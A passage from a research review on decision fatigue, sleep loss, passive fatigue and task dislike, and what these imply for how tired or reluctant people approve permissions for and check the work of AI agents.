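"Decision fatigue" is the idea that making many decisions in a row wears people down, so they fall back on whichever answer takes the least effort. The most famous evidence comes from a study by Danziger and colleagues, who examined 1,112 Israeli parole hearings over ten months (Mind Hacks, *Hungry judges less likely to grant parole*, 2011). The judges' two food breaks split each day into three sessions. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Collins's *Hungry judges* (2011), the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

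An effect that large would be far larger than any found in the laboratory, and few researchers now accept its size. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* points out that sessions varied in length, so the near-zero approval rates at the end are based on few cases. If prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, or if judges put off long, promising cases until after a break, approvals would also fall before each break even if the judges never tired. Later studies of courts have had mixed results. One of the 23 studies in Choudhury and Saravanan's (2026) *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* analysed 39,157 cases and found small and inconsistent effects on release and bail decisions.

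Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied a setting that avoids most of these problems. Sweden's medical advice line employs specialist nurses who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. Calls go to whichever nurse is free, so nurses can't save the easy ones for later. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap between about 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. During that time, nurses who had been at work for 6.5 hours on average, and had taken about 26 calls, answered the same stream of patients as nurses who had been at work for little more than half an hour. The same nurses worked both shifts on different days, so the comparison is close to randomly assigning callers to tired or fresh nurses.

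The researchers tested two hypotheses, and fixed their methods before they had access to the data:

1. Tired nurses more often give the rating that they usually give for that type of call.
2. Tired nurses give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to a doctor is safe and saves further questions.

The researchers derived both hypotheses from the effort-cost account. If gathering information feels like more effort, a nurse will gather less of it and rely more on what she already expects. They tested each one during the shift overlap and again by comparing calls just before and just after breaks.

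None of the four tests supported decision fatigue. In each test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect (a Bayes factor above 22).

This is less decisive than it sounds, because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis predicts. The statistical model for urgency put most of its weight on shifts larger than the whole five-point scale, so the rival hypothesis would do badly if the true effect were small. If the model had predicted effects of around *d* = 0.2, the size the researchers designed the study to detect, the urgency test in the shift overlap would have favoured neither hypothesis.

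Nurses late in their shift gave urgency ratings that were higher by *d* = 0.05 (plausible range roughly zero to 0.10). Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher (range 6% lower to 20% higher). Before breaks, both measures moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. A very small effect remains possible, but the study rules out both a collapse like the one reported for the judges and the more modest effect that the researchers were looking for.

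Andersson and colleagues' finding does not show that a tired reviewer is as good as a fresh one. They didn't measure how tired the nurses felt, and they had no record of which ratings were correct. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average rating might not change. The nurses also had a decision-support system to guide them through each call and a patient on the line who expected answers. A user facing a permission prompt has neither, and can dismiss it with one key.

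### Field studies that report an effect

Many studies of doctors find that their decisions change as work goes on. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 visits to Australian family doctors. For every 15 patients a doctor had already seen that day, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by about 9%, while the odds of prescribing statins fell by 21% and those of prescribing osteoporosis drugs by 25%. The researchers had predicted all three changes, reasoning that an antibiotic is often the quick way to end a visit, whereas a preventive drug takes some explaining. They had also predicted more prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), but opioid prescriptions didn't change and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell.

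*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m. Emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0% by noon, dropped after lunch and rose again by the end of the day. Antibiotic prescriptions showed no consistent trend, although Baumeister and Inzlicht cite rising antibiotic use as a reliable sign of fatigue.

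Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, looked for signs of poor decisions by 43 hospital doctors, such as prescribing two drugs that work against each other. These signs were no more common after many days of work in a row, but they were more common on busy days, when each extra patient raised the odds of at least one by 11%. However, a doctor with more patients also has more chances for something to go wrong. If every patient carried the same risk, going from 13 patients to 14 would raise the odds by about 9%, so fatigue would explain little of the increase.

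The results also conflict between studies of the most similar jobs. An earlier study of 150 nurses, also in Choudhury and Saravanan's review, found that they made more cautious decisions the longer they had worked since their last break. Andersson and colleagues found no such pattern around breaks in Sweden.

The effects of decision fatigue are also hard to predict. Researchers have counted refusing parole, prescribing an antibiotic, not prescribing a statin and sending a patient to hospital as the easy way out. Each classification is plausible, but a theory that can explain either a rise or a fall afterwards is little help in predicting which will happen. With a permission prompt, the easiest answer is usually to approve. If the interface makes refusing just as quick, a tired user might refuse everything instead.

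### Why the clock is a poor measure of fatigue

Most of this research infers fatigue from the hour, the time worked or the number of cases seen, but the hour can be misleading. In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues found almost no difference between tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day, so the rise is less likely to come from decision fatigue than from different patients calling at different hours, partly because other clinics have closed.

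The army clinics could have a similar problem. Soldiers who wake up ill may go to the doctor first thing, so doctors would grant more sick leave in the morning. A doctor whose clinic is about to close can't keep a worrying patient under observation, so may send him to hospital. In Australia, patients with a sudden infection may take whatever appointment is left at the end of the day. Maier and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit.

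Tiredness also does not rise steadily through the day. *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* measured tiredness directly in intensive-care doctors at one hospital and found that average scores changed little over a shift. Doctors who made more decisions per hour ended with more decision fatigue, but some of the worst scores for fatigue and mood came on quiet, evenly paced shifts. A rule based on hours worked would miss both patterns.

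### What a deployer can rely on

A deployer can reasonably assume that people who have just done half an hour or more of demanding mental work will, on average, do somewhat worse at a task that needs self-control. The best estimate of the drop is about a third of a standard deviation, and it comes from laboratory tasks with no real consequences. A deployer can also reasonably expect much of this drop to come from unwillingness to make an effort, so a tired reviewer may still try when a request looks important. This second assumption is less certain because direct evidence on mental effort is limited, and it only helps if reviewers can easily see which requests are important.

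Teams can reasonably assume that a short task, such as ten minutes of tedious form-filling, won't affect judgement on the next approval.

There is no good evidence that judgement collapses before lunch, fails after some fixed number of decisions, or recovers with a snack. The parole figures are the least credible numbers in the field, so they are a poor justification for a safeguard. The Swedish result doesn't justify dropping a safeguard either, because it concerns trained nurses partway through a normal working day and has no bearing on an engineer woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. Experiments in which tired people supervise machines are better evidence of how people will treat an agent.

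Suppose a company requires a second approval for every deployment after 6 p.m. The rule would slow down a developer who slept until noon and has just started work, but not a colleague who has been fixing an outage since 5 a.m. and approves a deployment at 2 p.m. It would also encourage people to deploy just before 6 p.m. to avoid the second approval. If a deployment is risky enough to need a second approval in the evening, the company should require one at any hour. If the company believes its reviewers get worse at night, it can test this by planting errors at different hours.

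## Predicting how tired people use automation

The experiments closest to a tired person overseeing an AI agent put tired people in charge of other machines, such as a simulated self-driving car, a life-support system or a sonar display that marks possible targets. Most of these experiments fixed the amount of automation in advance and measured how well people supervised it, so they are much better evidence on how tired people check automation than on how much automation tired people choose to allow.

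### Choosing to hand over control

In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (2012), Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues had people drive for 35 minutes in monotonous conditions. Some could switch on full automation when they liked, while the rest had to drive throughout. According to the abstract, drivers who were fatigued before they set off were more likely to choose automation.

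The automation did not relieve their fatigue, and using it increased their distress. In the last five minutes, everyone had to drive by hand and respond to an emergency, and the group that had been offered automation was slower to start steering.

Gerald Matthews, one of the co-authors, later summarised the choice of automation differently. His slides, *Task-Induced Fatigue, Operator Engagement and the Control of Attention*, compare 44 drivers who used the automation with 49 who could have but didn't, and report that "engagement" before the drive predicted greater use. Engagement here means energy, motivation and concentration, and the slides describe low engagement as central to fatigue. Read literally, this means that fresher drivers were more likely to choose automation, which is the opposite of the finding in the abstract. Matthews's slides for another talk, *Accounting for Fatigue in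 Systems Design and Operations*, use the same wording. *Individual differences and automation choice in simulated driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2011), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same experiment, mentions only that drivers who chose automation were more distressed.

The slides may be loosely worded, and a journal abstract deserves more weight than a slide. But anyone relying on this result should first check the pre-drive engagement scores in the full paper.

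Even if the abstract is right, the result is only a correlation, because nobody assigned drivers to arrive tired. Those who arrived tired may also have disliked driving. Unlike a tired developer, the drivers couldn't stop and rest, and they could only choose between driving and not driving, with no option in between. The experiment therefore tested whether tired people hand over a task, and doesn't show how much access they would give an agent.

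*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) offers tentative evidence from real roads. For six to eight weeks, 30 commuters drove cars that could steer and keep their distance from the car ahead but needed constant supervision. The researchers told them to drive without the automation one day a week. Coders then checked videos of the drives for yawns, heavy eyelids and nodding heads.

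Drivers showed more of these signs of tiredness with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually on the same days. But they did not show significantly more than on the days without automation, so the automation itself probably didn't tire them. Perhaps they switched it on when they felt tired. They used it less in heavy traffic and bad weather, so they may also have switched it on along quiet stretches of road, where even a rested driver might yawn. The videos can't separate these explanations.

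### Checking a diagnosis after 20 hours awake

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the most direct test of whether tired people check less. They trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide. Occasionally something broke, such as a valve that started to leak, and an alarm went off. An automated aid then diagnosed the fault, and the student had to order the right repair. For half of the students the aid only gave a diagnosis, while for the others it also carried out the whole repair once they confirmed.

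To check a diagnosis, a student clicked on the relevant tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers recorded which readings each student opened before ordering a repair, so they could see whether the student had really checked the diagnosis. The students also had two less important jobs, which were to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and to click on an icon as soon as it appeared.

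Each student worked a day session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and a night session between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The sessions were a week apart, and half of the students did the night session first. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions and then gave a wrong diagnosis, which 16 students saw during the day and 16 at night.

By day, 7 of the 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with only 1 of the 16 at night. The sleepy students here were less prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong.

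They also checked more when the aid was right. At night they took an average of 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6 seconds by day, and opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92%. Tiredness could have slowed them down, but that wouldn't explain why they opened more readings. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened only 61.5% of the readings that would have exposed it, while the nine who caught it had opened them all.

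The researchers had thought sleepy students might check less to save effort. They explain the opposite result with a theory that tired people maintain their performance on whatever they see as their main task and neglect the others. The students reported more effort at night and became slower to click on the icon as the night went on. These findings also fit the view that fatigue makes effort more burdensome, since people may still make the effort where it seems to matter. The researchers suggest that checking may also have helped the students stay awake. If so, the benefit might disappear when people have plenty of other work to do.

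In the last part of the night session, the students had to work without the aid. Those whose aid had been carrying out the repairs took longer to find faults at night than by day. Someone who has let an agent do everything until 4 a.m. may likewise struggle to take over when it fails, even if they review its work carefully.

### How far the Berlin result reaches

The comparison of 7 students with 1 is fragile. If sleep loss made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. One more error at night would have raised that figure to 11%. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70% by day, and from nearly zero to 30% at night. The comparison of readings is more reliable, because all 32 students worked both by day and at night, but the rise from 92% to 97% is small.

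The setting also favoured careful checking. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check it. The students had spent four hours in training and passed a test the next day. They received €150 and wore devices that monitored when they got up, and the experiment recorded their clicks. A full check took a few clicks and showed whether the diagnosis was right.

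A person at home has few of these advantages. The evidence about an agent's work may be spread over 20 changed files, nobody will know whether she opened them, and she can stop and go to bed. More importantly, she may not see checking as her main task. If she mainly wants to get the website moved tonight, reading the agent's commands may matter to her about as much as the carbon dioxide log mattered to the students. The researchers' own theory would then predict that she will check less when tired.

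In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator to compare students at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night. Before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. They also took more steps to check the wrong diagnosis than an earlier correct one, while the 5 p.m. group checked both equally.

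But the early group's extra effort did not make them more accurate. When the aid was wrong, only 17% of repair attempts were correct on average, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. The students had trained on the simulator for only 30 to 40 minutes, two or three days earlier, so many may not have known what the readings meant.

In a separate test, the same researchers gave students four tasks at once. The students did nearly everything as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m., but they noticed a red warning light only 64% of the time at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m. This difference appeared only when another task, keeping a target centred, was at its hardest. Students in earlier work had rated watching for such signals as boring and unimportant, so the result also fits the theory that tired people neglect their less important tasks.

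### Tired experts and their confidence

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 US service members who do this kind of supervision for a living. They stayed awake for 24 hours and searched sonar images of the seabed for objects that might be threats. An automated aid circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, and its error rates stayed about the same all night.

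The operators found 79% of the main targets when rested, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. They accepted 27% of the aid's wrong circles when rested, 21% after midnight and 23% the next morning. Smith and colleagues treat this as no change, but their test was inconclusive because the data were about equally likely with or without an effect of fatigue.

We can't credit the aid with keeping performance steady, because nobody worked without it at night. In the researchers' earlier work, operators had also kept up their performance overnight without an aid. Practice may have hidden some loss from fatigue too, since the operators' first session with the aid took 103 minutes and their last took 73.

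Tired operators did get worse at judging their own work. Smith and colleagues measured how well an operator's confidence separated correct calls from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average fell from 0.75 to 0.70, mainly because tired operators were more confident about their false alarms. A team that asks its reviewers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about should therefore expect this to work somewhat less well at the end of a long night.

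The operators' trust in the aid fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but they did not reject its circles more often. A tired reviewer's stated trust in an agent may be a poor predictor of how closely she checks it.

### Watching with little to do

People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call vigilance decline. Matthews describes a standard laboratory task that produces it within 12 minutes. In a study he reports, about 450 people monitored a military display for an hour, and those who felt more engaged were better at telling targets from other signals, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.39.

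Automation can cause this loss of engagement by leaving people with nothing to do. In *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues), one group of students drove through gusts of wind that needed constant correction, a second sat in a self-driving car and watched for a failure signal that never came, and a third drove normally. The gusts caused stress and a sense of overload, while the automated car caused a large fall in engagement, the characteristic sign of passive fatigue.

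In a second experiment with 168 students, Saxby and colleagues added an emergency. Only passive fatigue slowed braking and steering, and it made a crash more likely. Fatigue may not explain the whole delay, since drivers coming out of automation also had less recent practice at the wheel. However, lack of practice does not easily explain why, as Matthews reports, drivers who answered text messages while the car drove itself reacted faster in a later emergency, although texting during normal driving slowed them down. A follow-up with phone conversations and trivia games found no such benefit.

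*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* found that drivers' performance on a detection task began to decline after 40 minutes of automated driving. In other driving research, long automated drives changed drivers' state but did not affect how well they took back control, which depended much more on the traffic situation at that moment.

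More automation doesn't always cause more fatigue. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students ran a simulated air traffic control sector. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might be on a collision course, and for the other half it resolved the conflicts itself. Both groups reported similar fatigue, perhaps because the students with more automation were still busy accepting aircraft into the sector and handing them off.

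In both groups, the automation silently missed 6 of 30 conflicts, and the students had to catch those 6 themselves. The students rated their fatigue on a ten-point scale every three minutes. When a student's fatigue rose one point above her own average, her odds of catching the next missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.4. A student who usually catches half of them would then catch about 42%. Students whose average fatigue was higher than the others' also caught fewer.

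When analysed alone, the group with more automation showed no significant effect of fatigue. This is weak evidence that such automation protects tired people, because a statistical model that allowed fatigue to affect the two groups differently predicted the results no better than one that didn't. The result is also less settled than the sample size suggests, because the experiment didn't reproduce the same team's earlier finding that students with low fatigue reacted faster as they became more tired.

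### Why some checks survive tiredness

These findings conflict less if we separate responding to an alarm from noticing a silent failure. In the Berlin experiment, an alarm announced every fault, and the student only had to decide whether the diagnosis was right. In the air traffic experiment, nothing marked the conflicts that the automation missed. Clegg and colleagues used an alarm in the life-support task so that nobody would fail just because they hadn't noticed the fault, and students responded to it as quickly at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. The red light in their other test was much easier to overlook.

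Two simulations of drone control suggest that tired people skip tasks more than they defer to automation. In one, Matthews and his colleagues had operators control three drones for an hour while automation suggested answers to two surveillance tasks. Under a heavy workload, less engaged operators left more images unexamined (correlations of −0.41 and −0.31 between engagement and neglect) but were no more likely to follow the automation's suggestions. In the other, a monotonous two-hour simulation, Matthews reports that operators used the automation less and less over time.

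A permission prompt resembles the Berlin alarm because the agent stops and a person has to respond. If a tired user ignores the prompt, the action doesn't run. When an agent works under a standing rule or an automated reviewer, most of its actions produce no prompt, so a tired user who skips her review lets mistakes through. Reducing the number of prompts may reduce habituation, but it also replaces responding to prompts, which tired people sometimes do well, with reviewing unprompted, which they tend to do badly.

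Prompts lose this advantage if they are too frequent or too easy to dismiss. The Berlin students dealt with six faults in 40 minutes, every alarm was real, and a wrong repair left the warning light on. A developer may receive dozens of prompts in that time, nearly all for harmless commands, and see no immediate sign that she has approved a bad one.

### Predictions by state and decision

The table shows how the evidence bears on the two claims that tired people grant more and check less. Its last row covers studies that measured how tired or disengaged people felt but did not establish why.

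| State | Do people grant more? | Do people check less? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | Untested | Contradicted when an alarm calls for a check (Berlin experiment). Untested for silent failures, though people missed more warning lights at 5 a.m. even without sleep deprivation (Clegg and colleagues) |
| Mental fatigue | Untested | Supported by a correlation for silent failures (Griffiths and colleagues). Untested for approving or refusing a request |
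| Passive fatigue | Untested | Supported for reacting to sudden events (Saxby and colleagues). Untested for reviewing a recommendation |
| Tiredness or low engagement, cause unknown | Weakly supported for handing over a task (Neubauer and colleagues). Untested for the breadth of access | Supported for skipping tasks, contradicted for following automation (Matthews) |

None of these results comes from an experiment with AI agents. There appears to be no published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, that deliberately tires some people and compares them with rested people as they set an agent's permissions or review its work. Refusals among Anthropic's testers fell after 50 prompts, but nobody measured how tired the testers were, so this result doesn't show whether tiredness was the cause.

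The row on sleep loss also leaves out an important group, people who have just woken up. They are often groggy, and none of these experiments tested them in that state. The Berlin students had stayed awake for more than 20 hours, whereas an on-call engineer at 3 a.m. may have been asleep five minutes earlier.

The column on granting would be the easiest to fill. This would take the randomized experiment outlined earlier, with 40 minutes of hard mental work as the tiring task. If 40% of rested people choose full access, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% among tired people. Until someone runs that experiment, a deployer's assumption that tired users choose broader permissions is a reasonable guess, supported by one ambiguous driving study.

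## Predicting when people hand over tasks they dislike

A well-rested person may hand a task to an agent because she dislikes it, as the manager did with her mailbox of complaints. She may give it her tax return because she doesn't want to see what she owes, or have it answer an email from a relative she has fallen out with. Rest wouldn't change her mind, and the time of day and the number of prompts she has seen wouldn't predict her choice. She may check the agent's travel bookings carefully an hour later.

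To check the tax return, however, she would have to look at the figures she was avoiding. This suggests the hypothesis that people check an agent's work less when they dislike the task.

The hypothesis is more plausible for some kinds of dislike than others. If a taxpayer hates typing in 200 receipts, the agent removes most of the unpleasantness, and she can compare ten entries with the receipts in a few minutes. But checking the return exposes her to nearly everything she wanted to avoid if what she dreads is the size of her tax bill.

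### Avoiding effort and bad feelings

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested whether people avoid mental effort when they are free to choose. In one version, participants chose cards from two decks. Each card showed a digit, and its colour determined whether they had to judge it as odd or even, or as above or below five. The type of judgement changed often in one deck and rarely in the other, and participants came to favour the deck with fewer changes.

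In six experiments, people tended to choose the less demanding option, even when they hadn't noticed how the options differed. Wanting to make fewer errors or finish sooner didn't fully explain this tendency. The effort was slight and little was at stake, so we can't infer from these experiments how much risk someone would accept to avoid an evening of filling in forms.

People also put off unpleasant tasks. *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) combined 691 correlations from earlier research and found a correlation of about 0.40 between how unpleasant people find a task and how much they procrastinate. That is fairly strong for psychology, but it leaves about 84% of the variation in procrastination unexplained. It also doesn't show which causes the other, because a task may come to seem worse the longer someone puts it off.

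In *Procrastination and the Priority of Short-Term Mood Regulation*, a theoretical review, Sirois and Pychyl (2013) argue that people put a task off to feel better now and leave the consequences to their future selves. Until recently, this relief usually meant leaving the task undone. Handing the task to an agent can bring the same relief and also get the task done, which is often an improvement. But someone who delegated for relief has little reason to open the result.

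Some people also want to avoid blame for a decision. Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016), in *Passing the Buck*, found that people were especially likely to hand over a choice between unappealing options when it would affect somebody else. They preferred to give it to a person with the authority to take responsibility, even one with no special expertise. An AI agent has no such authority, so a manager choosing whose holiday to cancel might gain less from delegating to it. But she might find it easier to tell her staff that the software decided. The experiments involved human delegates, so they don't settle which is more likely.

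### Why a careful person might grant too much

Economists attribute some of these choices to present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*, a survey of students in Changde, China, cites field evidence that students with stronger present bias are more likely to finish their work late.

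O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) set out a simple model in *Doing It Now or Later*. If *u*₀ is what a person gains or loses today, *u*₁ tomorrow, and so on, then today she values a plan at:

*u*₀ + β × (δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary discounting, which reduces the value of each later day a little more. Over a few days it makes almost no difference, so we can set it to 1. The factor β reduces the value of everything after today by the same proportion. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger bias.

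Suppose that giving an agent full access saves 5 units of effort now and adds 6 units of expected loss later, such as a 1% chance of damage worth 600. A person without present bias refuses, because 6 is more than 5. With β = 0.7, the later loss feels like 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so she grants the access even though she knows the expected loss is 6.

Her answer also depends on when she decides. If she decides the day before, the effort and the loss are both in the future, so β shrinks them equally and she refuses. This is the main reason to choose permissions before the work begins, perhaps with a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts one's own later choices.

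It takes much less bias to put off safeguards than to grant full access. Suppose setting up the safeguards is a burden of 30 units, and each day's delay adds 2 units of expected loss later. Waiting until tomorrow raises the total to 32, which feels like 32β today. A person will therefore delay whenever 32β is less than 30, which means whenever β is below about 0.94. With β = 0.9, the person in the first example would refuse full access, since 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 5, but she would still put off the safeguards.

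She may then never set them up. If she wrongly expects to act tomorrow, she compares acting today with waiting one day, and tomorrow she makes the same comparison again. After 15 days, she has lost as much from the delay as she would have from the setup. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive. They call someone who foresees her own delays sophisticated. With β = 0.7, a sophisticated person would accept a delay of six days, which feels like 0.7 × 42 = 29.4, but not seven, which feels like 30.8. Her delays stay short because she would rather act today than wait a week.

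These numbers are illustrative. Delegating a disliked task does not by itself show bias. If dread raised the saving in the first example from 5 to 8, a person with no present bias would also grant full access. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models a student who can let AI write an essay. She will accept an essay somewhat worse than her own if it saves enough effort and time, but she is less willing to do so when the reward for quality is higher.

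To detect present bias, a researcher could ask people on Monday how much access an agent should have on Friday, then ask again on Friday when the work is in front of them. If people generally chose broader access on Friday without having learned anything new about the job, that would suggest present bias.

### Which tasks people want agents to do

In surveys, relief from tedious work is a common reason for using agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of these, 80.3% used them to finish faster, 63.5% used them to offload tedious or repetitive work, and 50.2% hoped they would make development less mentally demanding. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers favoured automation for 46.1% of 844 tasks from their own occupations, often because it would free time for more valuable work.

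Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, came closer to measuring dislike. They had 202 US workers rate tasks from their own jobs on five statements, such as "The task feels pointless". When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers' wish to have AI do all of it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. This is a correlation, and a task can be unpleasant without being pointless, such as a conversation that a person dreads but considers very important.

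People also hand over tasks for many reasons other than dislike. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, autonomy and positive feelings. Exposure here means what AI may be used for, which can differ from what workers would choose to give up. In *The New Calculator?* (2025), 5 of 26 students linked their decisions not to use AI to enjoying the work.

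In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about automating 45 tasks from daily life and work. On a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (the entire task), the average preference was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor, with each extra point of trust associated with a preference for 0.47 points more automation. Participants who had done a task also rated how they felt about doing it, from very negative to very positive. The researchers left those ratings out of their models, so the data for a direct test of dislike may already exist.

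An experiment also suggests that people rely on an AI mainly according to how accurate they think it is, and less according to their confidence in themselves. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, deciding each time whether to accept a simulated AI's answer. The paper's abstract reports that self-confidence had an effect of its own, but its introduction reports no such effect once beliefs about the AI were taken into account.

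Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who finished a task rating its accuracy 10 points higher began the next, unrelated task rating it 3 to 4 points higher. A person might therefore hand over a tax return she dreads partly because the agent has done well with her emails. But participants didn't choose which tasks to do, so the experiment can't show how dislike of a task and trust in the AI combine.

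People's statements about delegation may also be a poor guide to what they do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data analysis with an agent. The professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Surveys can suggest which jobs people will hand over, but a deployer should check logs to see how much access people give the agent along with those jobs.

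### Whether avoidance reduces checking

No study appears to have directly tested whether people avoid checking work they dislike. The closest evidence comes from Ghia and colleagues, who also asked workers how much they would need to collaborate on each task if AI assisted. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, workers rated the collaboration needed about 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale. For the most pointless tasks, they also preferred fast, simple and decisive agents, and cared less about whether agents explained themselves.

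This fits the hypothesis, but another possible explanation is that many of these tasks need less attention. The workers were judging what a task requires and didn't report whether they would look at the result.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. The researchers compared autonomy in 11 activities with approval of seven types of action, and found this relationship in 48 of the 77 combinations, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.43. The survey doesn't show whether dislike of a task, trust in agents or tolerance for risk explains both behaviors.

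The details count somewhat against the hypothesis. Autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was associated with less review of all seven types of action. Autonomy in documentation, which many programmers regard as a chore, was not, though we might expect the opposite pattern if dislike were the main cause. However, differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 27.6% for differences between developers, so a deployer may learn more from how a person usually works than from the kind of task.

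Checking an agent's work can also be unpleasant, so a person who hands over a dull task may end up with another one she dislikes. Half of the developers both said that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. They most often gave that rating to understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

People who expect to check an AI's work may decide not to delegate at all. Six of the 26 students in *The New Calculator?* said that verifying or adapting AI output might not be worth the effort, and one reasoned that, with all the fact-checking, "you may as well just do it yourself". A laborious check discourages delegation when someone counts it as part of the effort of delegating. Someone who wants to escape the task can keep that expected effort low by planning to skip the check or leave it for tomorrow. If both people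 say they intend to check, they would look the same at the moment they delegate.

An experiment could separate dislike from the other explanations. Participants would have an agent draft replies to customers. Half would get insulting complaints and half polite messages about the same problems, so that a correct reply needs the same facts. Each participant would get one draft with a planted error that she can notice only by opening the customer's message. If the hypothesis is right, fewer people will open the insulting messages. If half of the people with polite messages open the relevant one, about 95 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 30% in the group with insulting messages.

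### Students, chatbots and procrastination

People may use AI to escape work, or they may begin to put work off because AI is available. PsyPost's *ChatGPT linked to declining academic performance and memory loss in new study* reports on a survey that questioned 494 students in stages. Abbas, one of the researchers, lists procrastination among the possible consequences of excessive use, and workload and time pressure among the reasons students turn to AI. But PsyPost points out that the design can't rule out influence in both directions. Procrastination could also lead to AI use, since a student who has left an essay until the last night has an obvious reason to open a chatbot.

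Research on smartphones shows that such correlations can mislead. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* (Che, 2026) surveyed Chinese undergraduates four times, starting with 512, and separated lasting differences between students from changes within each student. A rise in a student's problematic phone use predicted more procrastination at the next survey in only one of the three intervals. Much of the correlation between phone use and procrastination may therefore come from some students being prone to both. The same could be true of chatbots, so a deployer shouldn't assume that giving people an agent will make them procrastinate.

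### Code suggestions outside working hours

If people hand over more when they would rather be doing something else, they might accept more of an AI's work at night and on weekends. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They found that US users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% on weekends.

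This pattern probably reflects who programs on weekends and what they work on, such as personal projects that are easier to suggest code for, rather than a decline in care. When the researchers compared each user's habits with the time of each suggestion, the hour itself mattered very little. Acceptance rates were about two percentage points higher at times when people usually worked. A user who normally programs only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when she did work. Reluctance to work at odd hours should have produced the opposite result.

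In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a technology company. Neither the time of day nor whether it was a workday distinguished accepted suggestions from rejected ones. However, they counted a difference only if it exceeded 0.147 on Cliff's delta, a measure that runs from −1 to 1. A gap as small as the one at GitHub would reach about 0.03 at most, so they would not have counted it, and the two results are compatible.

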